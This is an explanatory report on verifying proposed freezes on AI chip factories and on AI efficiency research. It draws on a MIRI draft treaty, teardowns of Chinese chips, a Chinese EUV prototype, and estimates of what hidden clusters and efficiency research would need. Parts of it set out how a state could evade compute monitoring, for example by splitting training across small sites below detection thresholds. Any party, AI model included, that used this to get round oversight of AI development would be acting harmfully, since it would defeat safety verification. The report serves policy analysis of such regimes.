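# Freezing Chip Factories and Freezing AI Efficiency Research: Verification and the Incentive to Cheat

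## What a freeze on chip factories and a freeze on efficiency research would each forbid

AI systems become more capable for two main reasons: developers train them on more and better chips, and researchers find ways to get more capability out of the same chips. Some proposals to halt or slow AI would therefore freeze both the factories that make advanced AI chips and the research that makes training more efficient. Their proponents hope to hold AI roughly where it is until people know how to make much more capable systems safe. The obvious difficulty is enforcement. A handful of very large factories make the chips, but thousands or tens of thousands of specialists have the skills to do the research, and they can share a useful idea by email.

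### How chips and methods combine

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on a chip. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Researchers call this computing power "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the three technical inputs to AI, and notes that better algorithms raise capability without requiring more compute.

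Effective compute puts the hardware and the methods into one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Efficiency here is measured relative to the methods in use at some starting date. Suppose a developer's chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in the time available, and its researchers find a technique that reaches the same capability with half the operations. The same chips can now do what would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the old methods, just as if the developer had bought a second, identical set. Multiplying computing power by efficiency is a simplification, since a technique may save a lot at one scale and little at another, but it shows the case for freezing both. If a developer quadruples its chips and triples its efficiency in one year, its effective compute rises twelvefold. Freezing only chips would still allow a threefold rise, and freezing only research would allow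 a fourfold rise.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it anyway. First, ordinary progress steadily lowers the compute that a given capability requires, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate they use. Second, a single invention occasionally lowers it by as much as several years of ordinary progress would, with little warning. Third, an approach very different from today's might need so few chips that limits on chips would barely constrain it.

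### The forms each freeze could take

"Freezing the fabs" (chip factories) could mean at least three rules, which would leave the world with very different amounts of compute.

The mildest rule forbids new leading-edge capacity. Existing factories keep running, so the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, though no longer at an accelerating rate, until yearly output only replaces the chips that wear out. For example, suppose output had doubled every year before the freeze and a chip lasts five years. The stock on the day of the freeze would equal about 1.9 years of current output. Over the next few years, it would grow to five years' worth, more than two and a half times as much, and then level off.

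Another rule forbids better manufacturing processes, each generation of which packs more and faster transistors onto a chip. Under this rule alone, firms could still build more factories of the current kind, and designers could still design better chips for the current process.

The strictest rule forbids the production of any chip that can train AI models. Fabs could still make processors for phones and cars, while the stock of AI chips would dwindle over one chip lifetime. The difficulty is defining which chips the rule covers. Scher and colleagues identify features that distinguish present AI chips, such as very large high-bandwidth memory and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, but they accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips and that designs will change.

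Research freezes differ in which stage of research they restrict. A ban on publication would slow the spread of new methods, but a laboratory could still discover one and keep it to itself. The ban would also deprive outsiders of their best evidence of how fast efficiency is improving. A loose precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

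A ban on experiments aims to prevent discoveries. Someone has to decide which experiments it covers, even though the same small training run might serve a medical application or test a general method for training larger models.

A ban on use forbids anyone to train with a method, wherever it came from. This version relies on control of the hardware. If inspectors read the code that runs in every large data centre, a secret technique is of little use to its discoverer without a hidden cluster, a group of chips that the inspectors do not know about.

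### The MIRI draft as a worked design

Scher and colleagues wrote out a complete treaty text in November 2025, with numbers, and it remains a convenient specimen because it combines limits on hardware with limits on research. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each holds a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. The unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The main limits are these:

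| Limit | Level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | The developer must report the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an already trained model |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training, apart from special exemptions |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a declared facility, open to inspection |

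These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-R1's training used four times as much compute as the highest one allows. The reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, was 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which this draft bans training outright. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody can predict from a training run's size exactly when a model becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

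The limits on training and on cluster size work together. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ on fairly optimistic assumptions. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lowest training limit, but exceeding the highest would be impractical. Efficiency research would weaken this protection. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the two years would shrink to eight months after one year for a model of the same capability. After three years, the cluster limit would have to fall from sixteen chips to less than one to give the same protection. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the equivalent limit would drop below a single home computer in the fifth year.

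Each country would first have to deal with existing chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, it would have to find every covered cluster on its territory, move it to a declared facility or declare its current location, and hand over a register. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those of 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Their own limit of sixteen is well within that range.

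The draft relies on tracking new chips. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly to the data centre, and any factory they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Other factories could continue production, but the Executive Council could cap yearly output, with room for replacements and modest expansion, to prevent countries from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing. If tracking proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would fall back on a complete ban on new AI chips. They also discuss scrapping existing chips and the supply chain, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from what the treaty permits to the capability it exists to prevent. They decided against scrapping them because they think monitoring can work and because the chips are useful for running today's models.

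The research rules cover four subjects: training methods that would greatly raise capability or cut the compute required, methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, advances in chip fabrication, and more efficient chip designs. The draft therefore includes the "no better process" version of a fab freeze as a restriction on research. For work on algorithms, it combines every form of research freeze. Governments would have to prevent prohibited experiments and bar anyone from funding the research or teaching or publishing its results. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed.

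The weak point in this part of the text is its vague wording. It restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capability or "dramatically" reduce compute, and a new office would decide case by case what those words cover. The hardware articles need far less interpretation, because an inspector can check their limit of sixteen by counting.

### Why hardware looks easier to control

Sastry and colleagues set out the standard version of this contrast in February 2024, 21 months before the MIRI draft. They argued that four properties make compute a good means for governments to control AI. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller or government can withhold. Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can measure operations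 per second, memory and bandwidth and compare the results with what was declared. The supply chain is concentrated because a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

Algorithms, data and trained models are what economists call non-rivalrous goods. One laboratory's use of a training trick doesn't stop another from using it, and copying it costs almost nothing. A state can take a chip away from its owner, but confiscating a paper doesn't remove the idea from anyone who has read it. Efficiency is also hard to measure from outside. An outsider can estimate it only by comparing a model's capabilities with the compute used to build it, and a developer may conceal both.

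The argument has limits, some of which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. They were writing about regulation in general, including subsidies and reporting rules, and they recommended leaving small-scale computing alone. They say that algorithmic progress could undermine control through compute, and that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Their point about detectability also applies to large clusters. If efficiency research continues until a dangerous model needs only a few dozen chips, the chips will still be countable in principle, but nobody will see them from a satellite or notice them on an electricity bill. How easily hardware can be controlled depends partly on how well the research freeze works, and the research freeze looks harder to enforce than the hardware freeze.

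In their summary, MIRI's researchers describe software as considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and propose controlling AI primarily through hardware, with research restrictions as a necessary supplement.

### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

No government has frozen its leading-edge chip factories or its efficiency research, and as of early December 2026 no international agreement requires one to.

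The closest thing to a forum is a new dialogue between the United States and China. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before leaving for China that the agenda was to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and open a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. His list included no limits on chips or research.

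Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Written statements after the talks did not include this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. MIRI's summary describes a gradual route to a treaty, starting with joint statements, domestic chip tracking and secure channels between officials, with verified limits on training coming only later. The incident channel would come early in that route.

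Washington already restricts chips, but for a different purpose than a freeze would. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule announced on 16 November that requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese firms cannot use them through data centres there. The rule limits who can receive chips but not how many chips factories can make. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported on 1 December that Congress was negotiating a requirement to track Nvidia chips sold abroad more closely. A tracking law could provide some of the records that a later freeze would need.

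A few legislators and some AI companies are pressing for stronger measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. On 30 November Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, asked for a government power to halt development temporarily, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of its rival OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Amodei also voluntarily postponed the main training run of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports a second voluntary step: after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving its successors. The six-week delay applies to the main run. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged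 in his notes that smaller-scale research inside the company continues and will recover part of the lost time.

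## How a forbidden chip factory would be detected

Nobody has yet had to catch a government breaking a freeze on chip factories, so the closest test is the American campaign since about 2018 to keep China from making or buying the most advanced chips. The campaign gave Chinese firms reasons to work quietly, and several did. How long outsiders took to notice this work is the best public evidence on whether chip factories are as visible as supporters of a freeze assume.

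### The factories and machines to watch

A fab builds chips on silicon wafers layer by layer. Lithography, the step that prints each layer's pattern with light, largely determines how small the circuits can be. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest patterns. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It plans to add 30% for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110 a year. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that one machine costs about $250 million and that the most advanced model weighs 180 tons. At 2026 capacity, an agency tracking every new EUV machine to its installation site would have to follow five or six a month.

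There are also few buyers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced processors, and Samsung and Intel are the other large leading-edge manufacturers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of fabs necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20.

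Each of these sites is enormous. TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. That year it budgeted more than $65 billion for three fabs on the site, or over $20 billion each. A large fab draws very roughly 100 megawatts day and night, about as much as 90,000 American homes use.

Tracking EUV machines would not detect every advanced chip factory, because SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes fairly advanced chips without them. It uses the previous kind of lithography, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV), and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. ASML can build about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its EUV figure, and fabs use them for a broad range of ordinary chips. So while an order for an EUV machine is itself a sign of leading-edge production, a verifier would have to know what the buyer of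 an immersion machine does with it.

### Traces from the first order to the finished chip

If a government that had signed a freeze decided to build a leading-edge fab anyway, the toolmakers would probably be the first outsiders to learn of it. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that a network of fabs around the Chinese electronics company Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis, a private firm, could estimate these purchases even though it describes the network as a scheme to evade sanctions. The US government could have demanded the exact amounts from the American companies that supplied more than half of the equipment.

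Orders can reveal a forbidden factory only while its builder depends on suppliers who are willing to disclose them. Scher and Thiergart would extend the tracking to raw materials and parts, from EUV machines to clean-room fittings, and think such a system might take one to three years to set up. They are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

Satellites can observe the next stage, construction. Scher and Thiergart rate the detection of new fabs from orbit as highly feasible with less than a year's preparation. If the Arizona schedule is typical, a verifier would have about three years of images to compare before the first chip appeared. However, images of a large industrial building don't show what it will make, and a permitted fab for memory or car chips would look much the same from above. Inspectors would therefore use the images to decide which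 sites to visit.

A fab runs without pause and uses large amounts of electricity and purified water. Steady, heavy electricity use would not by itself identify a hidden fab, because it is also normal for smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. Electricity readings are more useful for confirming that a known fab has stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes shutting down specific fabs and checking the result with satellite images and electricity monitoring.

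A fab also needs skilled staff, and a verifier could check where such people work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and think a country would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art production without them. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three ways to learn from staff: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews in which employees may unintentionally reveal something, and espionage by national agencies. A person with experience in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company normally learn of even a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of sign-off and leaves a paper trail. These methods are weakest against a project that only a small, closely watched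 group knows about, but a fab needs more people than that to run.

Finally, turning the fab's wafers into working AI chips requires high-bandwidth memory and an advanced packaging plant to join it to the processor. TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Unless the violator has also built its own memory and packaging industries, its output has to pass through plants that inspectors can watch.

How much these traces help depends on which freeze is in force. Orders and construction would expose a breach of the mildest rule, which forbids new capacity. But a firm could break a ban on making AI chips inside a declared fab, where only people in the building could tell. Scher and Thiergart propose resident inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and staff interviews, and think all of this could be in place within a year. They also suggest testing randomly selected chips against the approved design to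 verify built-in security features. The same test would reveal an AI processor that a fab had passed off as something else.

### Chips that outsiders took apart

A finished chip carries evidence of how it was made. A laboratory can open it, measure the spacing of the circuits under a microscope and compare the spacing with that of known processes. TechInsights, a Canadian company, does this for paying clients, and its work exposed three Chinese advances or purchases.

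The first was SMIC's. In 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC appeared to have made a chip with a 7-nanometre process, the most advanced that TechInsights had seen from the company. The chip, a small one for mining Bitcoin, had been shipping since July 2021, according to 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, so the public learned of it about a year later.

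Specialists then argued about what TechInsights had found. "7 nm" is the name of a generation and no longer refers to any single dimension on the chip. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that two of three key spacings were the same as in TSMC's older 10 nm process and one was larger. Negotiators of a freeze on better processes could avoid this argument by writing the permitted dimensions into the text. If they wrote "nothing beyond 7 nm", the parties could still dispute whether a fab had violated the freeze even after a teardown established what it had made.

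In 2023, a teardown of a Huawei phone revealed a more capable SMIC chip. Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August without giving any details of the processor's performance. About a week later, Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported TechInsights' finding that SMIC had made the processor on its most advanced 7 nm process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identifies this as the second generation of SMIC's 7 nm process, which works without EUV. The analysis was quick, but it could not start until the phone went on sale, and SMIC must have been making the chips for some time by then.

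The third case involved a known factory. TSMC says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since September 2020, when American rules cut Huawei off. In October 2024, Freifeld and Potkin reported in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* that TechInsights had opened Huawei's Ascend 910B, then considered the best Chinese AI chip, and found silicon made by TSMC. It matched an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped shipping to that company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. Silicon UK's *TSMC Stops Supplying Customer, After Discovery Of Restricted Chip* cites a Taiwanese official who dated the discovery to 11 October at the earliest.

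By then, TSMC had made more than two million of these pieces, called dies, according to government officials who spoke to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes its report. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) gives a figure of more than 2.9 million. Huawei's next model, the 910C, uses two dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for a million of them. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's shipments of all Ascend processors in 2025 at 805,000. On these estimates, Huawei had obtained more than a year's supply of AI processors before anyone stopped it.

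It is uncertain how long that took. Huawei released the 910B in 2022, so the lag could have been up to two years, but Tom's Hardware places the purchases in 2024, which would make it months. The length of the delay matters less than its cause, which was that the deception concerned who the customer was. TSMC's fabs were among the most closely observed factories in the world, but satellite images or electricity bills would have shown nothing wrong, because the fabs were supposed to be making chips. Inspectors at a fab would therefore need to know who had ordered each design and where the dies went after they left, which is why the MIRI draft tracks every AI chip to the data centre.

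All three cases probably make teardowns look more useful for detecting treaty violations than they would be. TechInsights could examine the chips because somebody was selling them or products that contained them. A state that broke a freeze to supply its own hidden cluster would have no reason to sell any chips. We also know only about the cases that somebody discovered. On the other hand, the dates are those of public discovery, and intelligence agencies may have known sooner. A treaty would also bring inspectors, who were not involved in any of these cases.

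### The lithography machine in Shenzhen

A new production tool proved easier to keep secret than a supply of chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the team had completed the prototype early that year, as part of a six-year government effort. By their account, it was already finished in April, when ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

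Huawei coordinated the project across a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and the machine filled nearly an entire factory floor. A team under ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a state optics institute had advertised online for lithography researchers at "uncapped" salaries. Anyone could have concluded from the patents and job advertisements that China was working on EUV, but the public didn't know how far it had got.

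The secrecy may have been less effective than it seems. When Reuters reported on the prototype, the machine had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades to reach commercial chips. If China takes even a fraction of that time, the world learned of the machine years before it could supply a fab, which is comfortable warning for a freeze on chip production.

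The same episode would count as a failure for a freeze on better manufacturing processes. The MIRI draft treats advances in fabrication as forbidden research, so the violation would have begun when the team started work, years before the public heard of it. This part of the hardware freeze has the same weakness as the freeze on algorithms, because enforcing it depends on learning what a group of specialists knows and how far their experiments have gone. The weakness is less severe here because the machines are so large.

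Journalists reported on the next Chinese tool at about the time it went into production. In July 2026, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company with no website, founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). A day earlier, The Information had reported that a state-backed company planned to build about five immersion machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. This is far fewer than ASML's 130, and JP Morgan analysts cautioned that a handful of tools is a long way from equipment fit for high-volume manufacturing. Yet even at five machines a year, journalists learned of the production and of the chipmakers due to receive the machines.

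| Case | Start | Public discovery | Lag | Source of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7 nm mining chip | Shipping from July 2021 | Mid-2022 | About a year | Teardown |
| SMIC's 7 nm phone chip | On sale late August 2023 | Early September 2023 | About a week from first sales | Teardown |
| TSMC dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B | Some time in 2022–2024 | October 2024 | Months to two years | Teardown |
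| EUV prototype | Complete in early 2025 | December 2025 | Under a year from completion, about six from the start of the effort | People with knowledge of the project |
| Chinese immersion machines | Company founded August 2023 | July 2026 | Nearly three years from founding, little or none from first production | People familiar with the matter |

Production is much harder to hide than research on tools because it needs a continuous flow of equipment, materials, workers and customers, any of which can give it away. A successful Chinese tool industry would remove one of the best traces, purchases from foreign toolmakers. The factories would still be visible, but the verifier would have fewer independent ways to check what they can do. The Dutch government can know when a fab buys from ASML, but foreigners can learn of a purchase from a state company in Shanghai only through spies, leaks or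 whatever access China has agreed to give inspectors. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, already expects Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, to depend much more heavily on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC than the 910C did.

### The chips that already exist

A perfectly enforced fab freeze would still leave untouched every chip that left a factory before it began. The best public account of this problem is by two researchers at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever enough computing capacity exists to violate an agreement, inspectors must have it under control. They divide the task into three problems:

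- preventing escape from the control regime, so that chips in monitored facilities do no forbidden work;
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes into a monitored facility;
- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips outside those facilities come under control.

A fab freeze falls under the second problem. Koopmanschap and Barten look for each policy's "enforcement breaking point", the size of facility or training run below which the policy stops working.

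Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring chips in known locations and tracking new chips to remain fairly effective. Inspectors who know where a chip is can watch it however few chips a violation needs, and can cut the building's power as a last resort. New chips come from so few suppliers that inspectors can track each one from the fab, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Both judgements assume that the governments involved let inspectors in and act on what they find. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

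Searching for existing chips is different because nobody has declared where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house about three million of them, or 15%. A determined search might find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and worked from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Owners are easier to identify than facilities, and the same data show which companies own 15.7 million of the chips, more than three-quarters of the total.

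That leaves 4.5 million chips. About 1.1 million are in a general category for China, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A single site of that size is hardly plausible, but the figure is worrying for an agreement with low limits. If each chip were about as powerful as an H100, a million would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters at the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen.

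If inspectors controlled all new chip production, the number of hidden chips couldn't grow. Inspectors would have a fixed number to find and would need to search for them only once, at the start of the agreement. A violator also couldn't replace chips that wore out, so the hidden stock would shrink, though only over the lifetime of a chip.

### Why the search for hidden clusters would fail first

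Satellites can find a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and removing that heat takes large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small with a large cooling plant stands out. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

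Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above ten megawatts. An installation with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive sign on the outside. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but they too show only the exterior, and they need permission to fly over the country.

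Electricity records also become less useful for detection as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. Inspectors could conceivably visit that many, though the estimate probably omits many sites in China. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents, at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power.

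The 10-megawatt threshold is uncertain because it rests on a single piece of open research by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses by one program don't establish that small sites are undetectable, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and they add that intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. Sites above the threshold could also be missed, because these figures assume an owner who is not trying to hide. If the owner is hiding, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger would be difficult to conceal.

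A violator could also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart cite methods for training one model jointly across data centres, so that twenty sites with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one site with 100,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, too little to detect reliably. They guess that a state would accept 30% higher costs to do this. They advise relying more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for data centres. Human sources may also help. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

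Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for frontier AI chips infeasible today and for the next few years, because such a plant is too large and complex. Fab controls could also fail, however, if dangerous models came to need far less computing power. Fewer and simpler chips would then be enough, and a smaller fab with older equipment might produce them without being noticed. But a cluster of those chips would always be smaller and harder to detect than the fab that made them, so inspectors would lose the ability to find clusters long before a secret fab became practical. By then, a violator with enough old chips would not need the fab.

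This argument covers only specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming processors and other consumer hardware, which are much more numerous and which nobody has proposed to register individually. If more efficient methods made this hardware good enough for forbidden training, inspectors could not trace it to its owners or gather it into monitored buildings.

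## What efficiency research needs: people, chips and time

A research freeze is meant to stop efficiency gains from making a dangerous model possible with so few chips that inspectors cannot find them. Sceptics reply that efficiency research costs little, that a great many people can do it, and that outsiders would not notice it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a cheap project could still depend on a few hundred rare specialists, and a project that needs only a handful of people could still use a warehouse full of chips.

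### What past discoveries cost in compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure how much computation algorithmic innovations require. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, started with Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 innovations that these models or their direct predecessors used in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. For each one, he estimated the total FLOP of all the experiments in the original paper and the capacity of the hardware used, in operations per second.

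Barnett concludes that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations on eight H100s. His table gives hardware figures for 23 of the 36 innovations, and thirteen of those used less computing capacity than eight H100s, some far less. Google's researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on one machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

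The other ten used the equivalent of about 8 to 485 H100s. Barnett classes eight of the ten as techniques for large-scale training. Most of these spread the work over many chips, so testing them takes many chips. A violator with a small hidden cluster could do without most of them. Methods for training across scattered sites would be more useful to a violator, but Barnett leaves estimating the resources needed to develop them to future work.

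The hardware figures have a gap where it matters. Thirteen innovations have none, and they include six of the seven whose experiments took more than 10²³ FLOP. The FLOP estimates cover the whole list:

| Total FLOP in the original experiments | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Mostly techniques for spreading training over many chips |
| Up to 10²¹ | 9 | The Transformer; FlashAttention, a faster way to run one of its core operations |
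| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 | Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model runs |
| 10²² to 4 × 10²³ | 12 | DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each word |

These amounts are small next to the limits in the MIRI draft. Two-thirds of Barnett's totals are below the draft's lowest threshold, 10²² FLOP, even though the threshold applies to a single training run and each total covers every experiment in a paper. None reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft bans training outright. The largest, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, was for a method of training models to predict several words at once. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets anyone own without monitoring, could perform that many operations in about nine months at full speed. Two years or more would be realistic, and some of the models might not have fitted in the chips' memory. For much of this research, a limit on chips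 would slow a violator down but wouldn't prevent the work.

Barnett counts only published successes. The research took more compute than that, because it included failed ideas, preliminary trials and later tests at larger scale. However, researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less. Barnett also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything that happens after pre-training.

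The requirements are also rising. Total FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold a year across the whole list. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would use around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be harder to do on a legal cluster, though it would still be difficult to detect by satellite. Some of the growth probably reflects what researchers had rather than what they needed, since someone with a thousand chips has little reason to limit an experiment to eight.

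### A public contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun shows what efficiency research on a few chips looks like day to day. Under the rules in Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. The model has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is tiny by current standards.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Much of this came from modest steps, such as adopting a newly released software library. Some steps kept the chips busier without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP was smaller than 31-fold.

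djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a record of 81.2 seconds that the blogger and two classmates set for a Yale course in May 2026. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made the result worse. The one that worked took about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds. At that speed, ten runs to confirm a result need less than a quarter of an hour of training on one machine.

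Tricks that help a tiny model may do nothing for a large one. The contest's best example of a trick that carried over is Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that decides how to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of text. Developers had used another optimizer, AdamW, almost universally for years. Muon takes the adjustment to a whole block of parameters and evens out its strength in different directions, so that a few directions don't dominate. It set the contest's third record, and METR notes that the developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4 to the list.

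Estimates of how much Muon saves differ widely. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon reached a given accuracy with 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) puts the saving at only 10–15% of the training text. Eight chips were enough to show that Muon worked in the contest, but using it in a frontier model took further engineering by Moonshot AI, a company with many more chips. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added a fix to stop certain internal values from growing out of control during training.

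Other results from the speedrun have carried over to a larger model. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy spent about three hours and roughly $73 training a model on one machine with eight H100s. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-2, and many of his recent improvements came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026). Training GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 chips a week and cost about $43,000, although better chips account for part of the difference.

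### Gains that grow with scale

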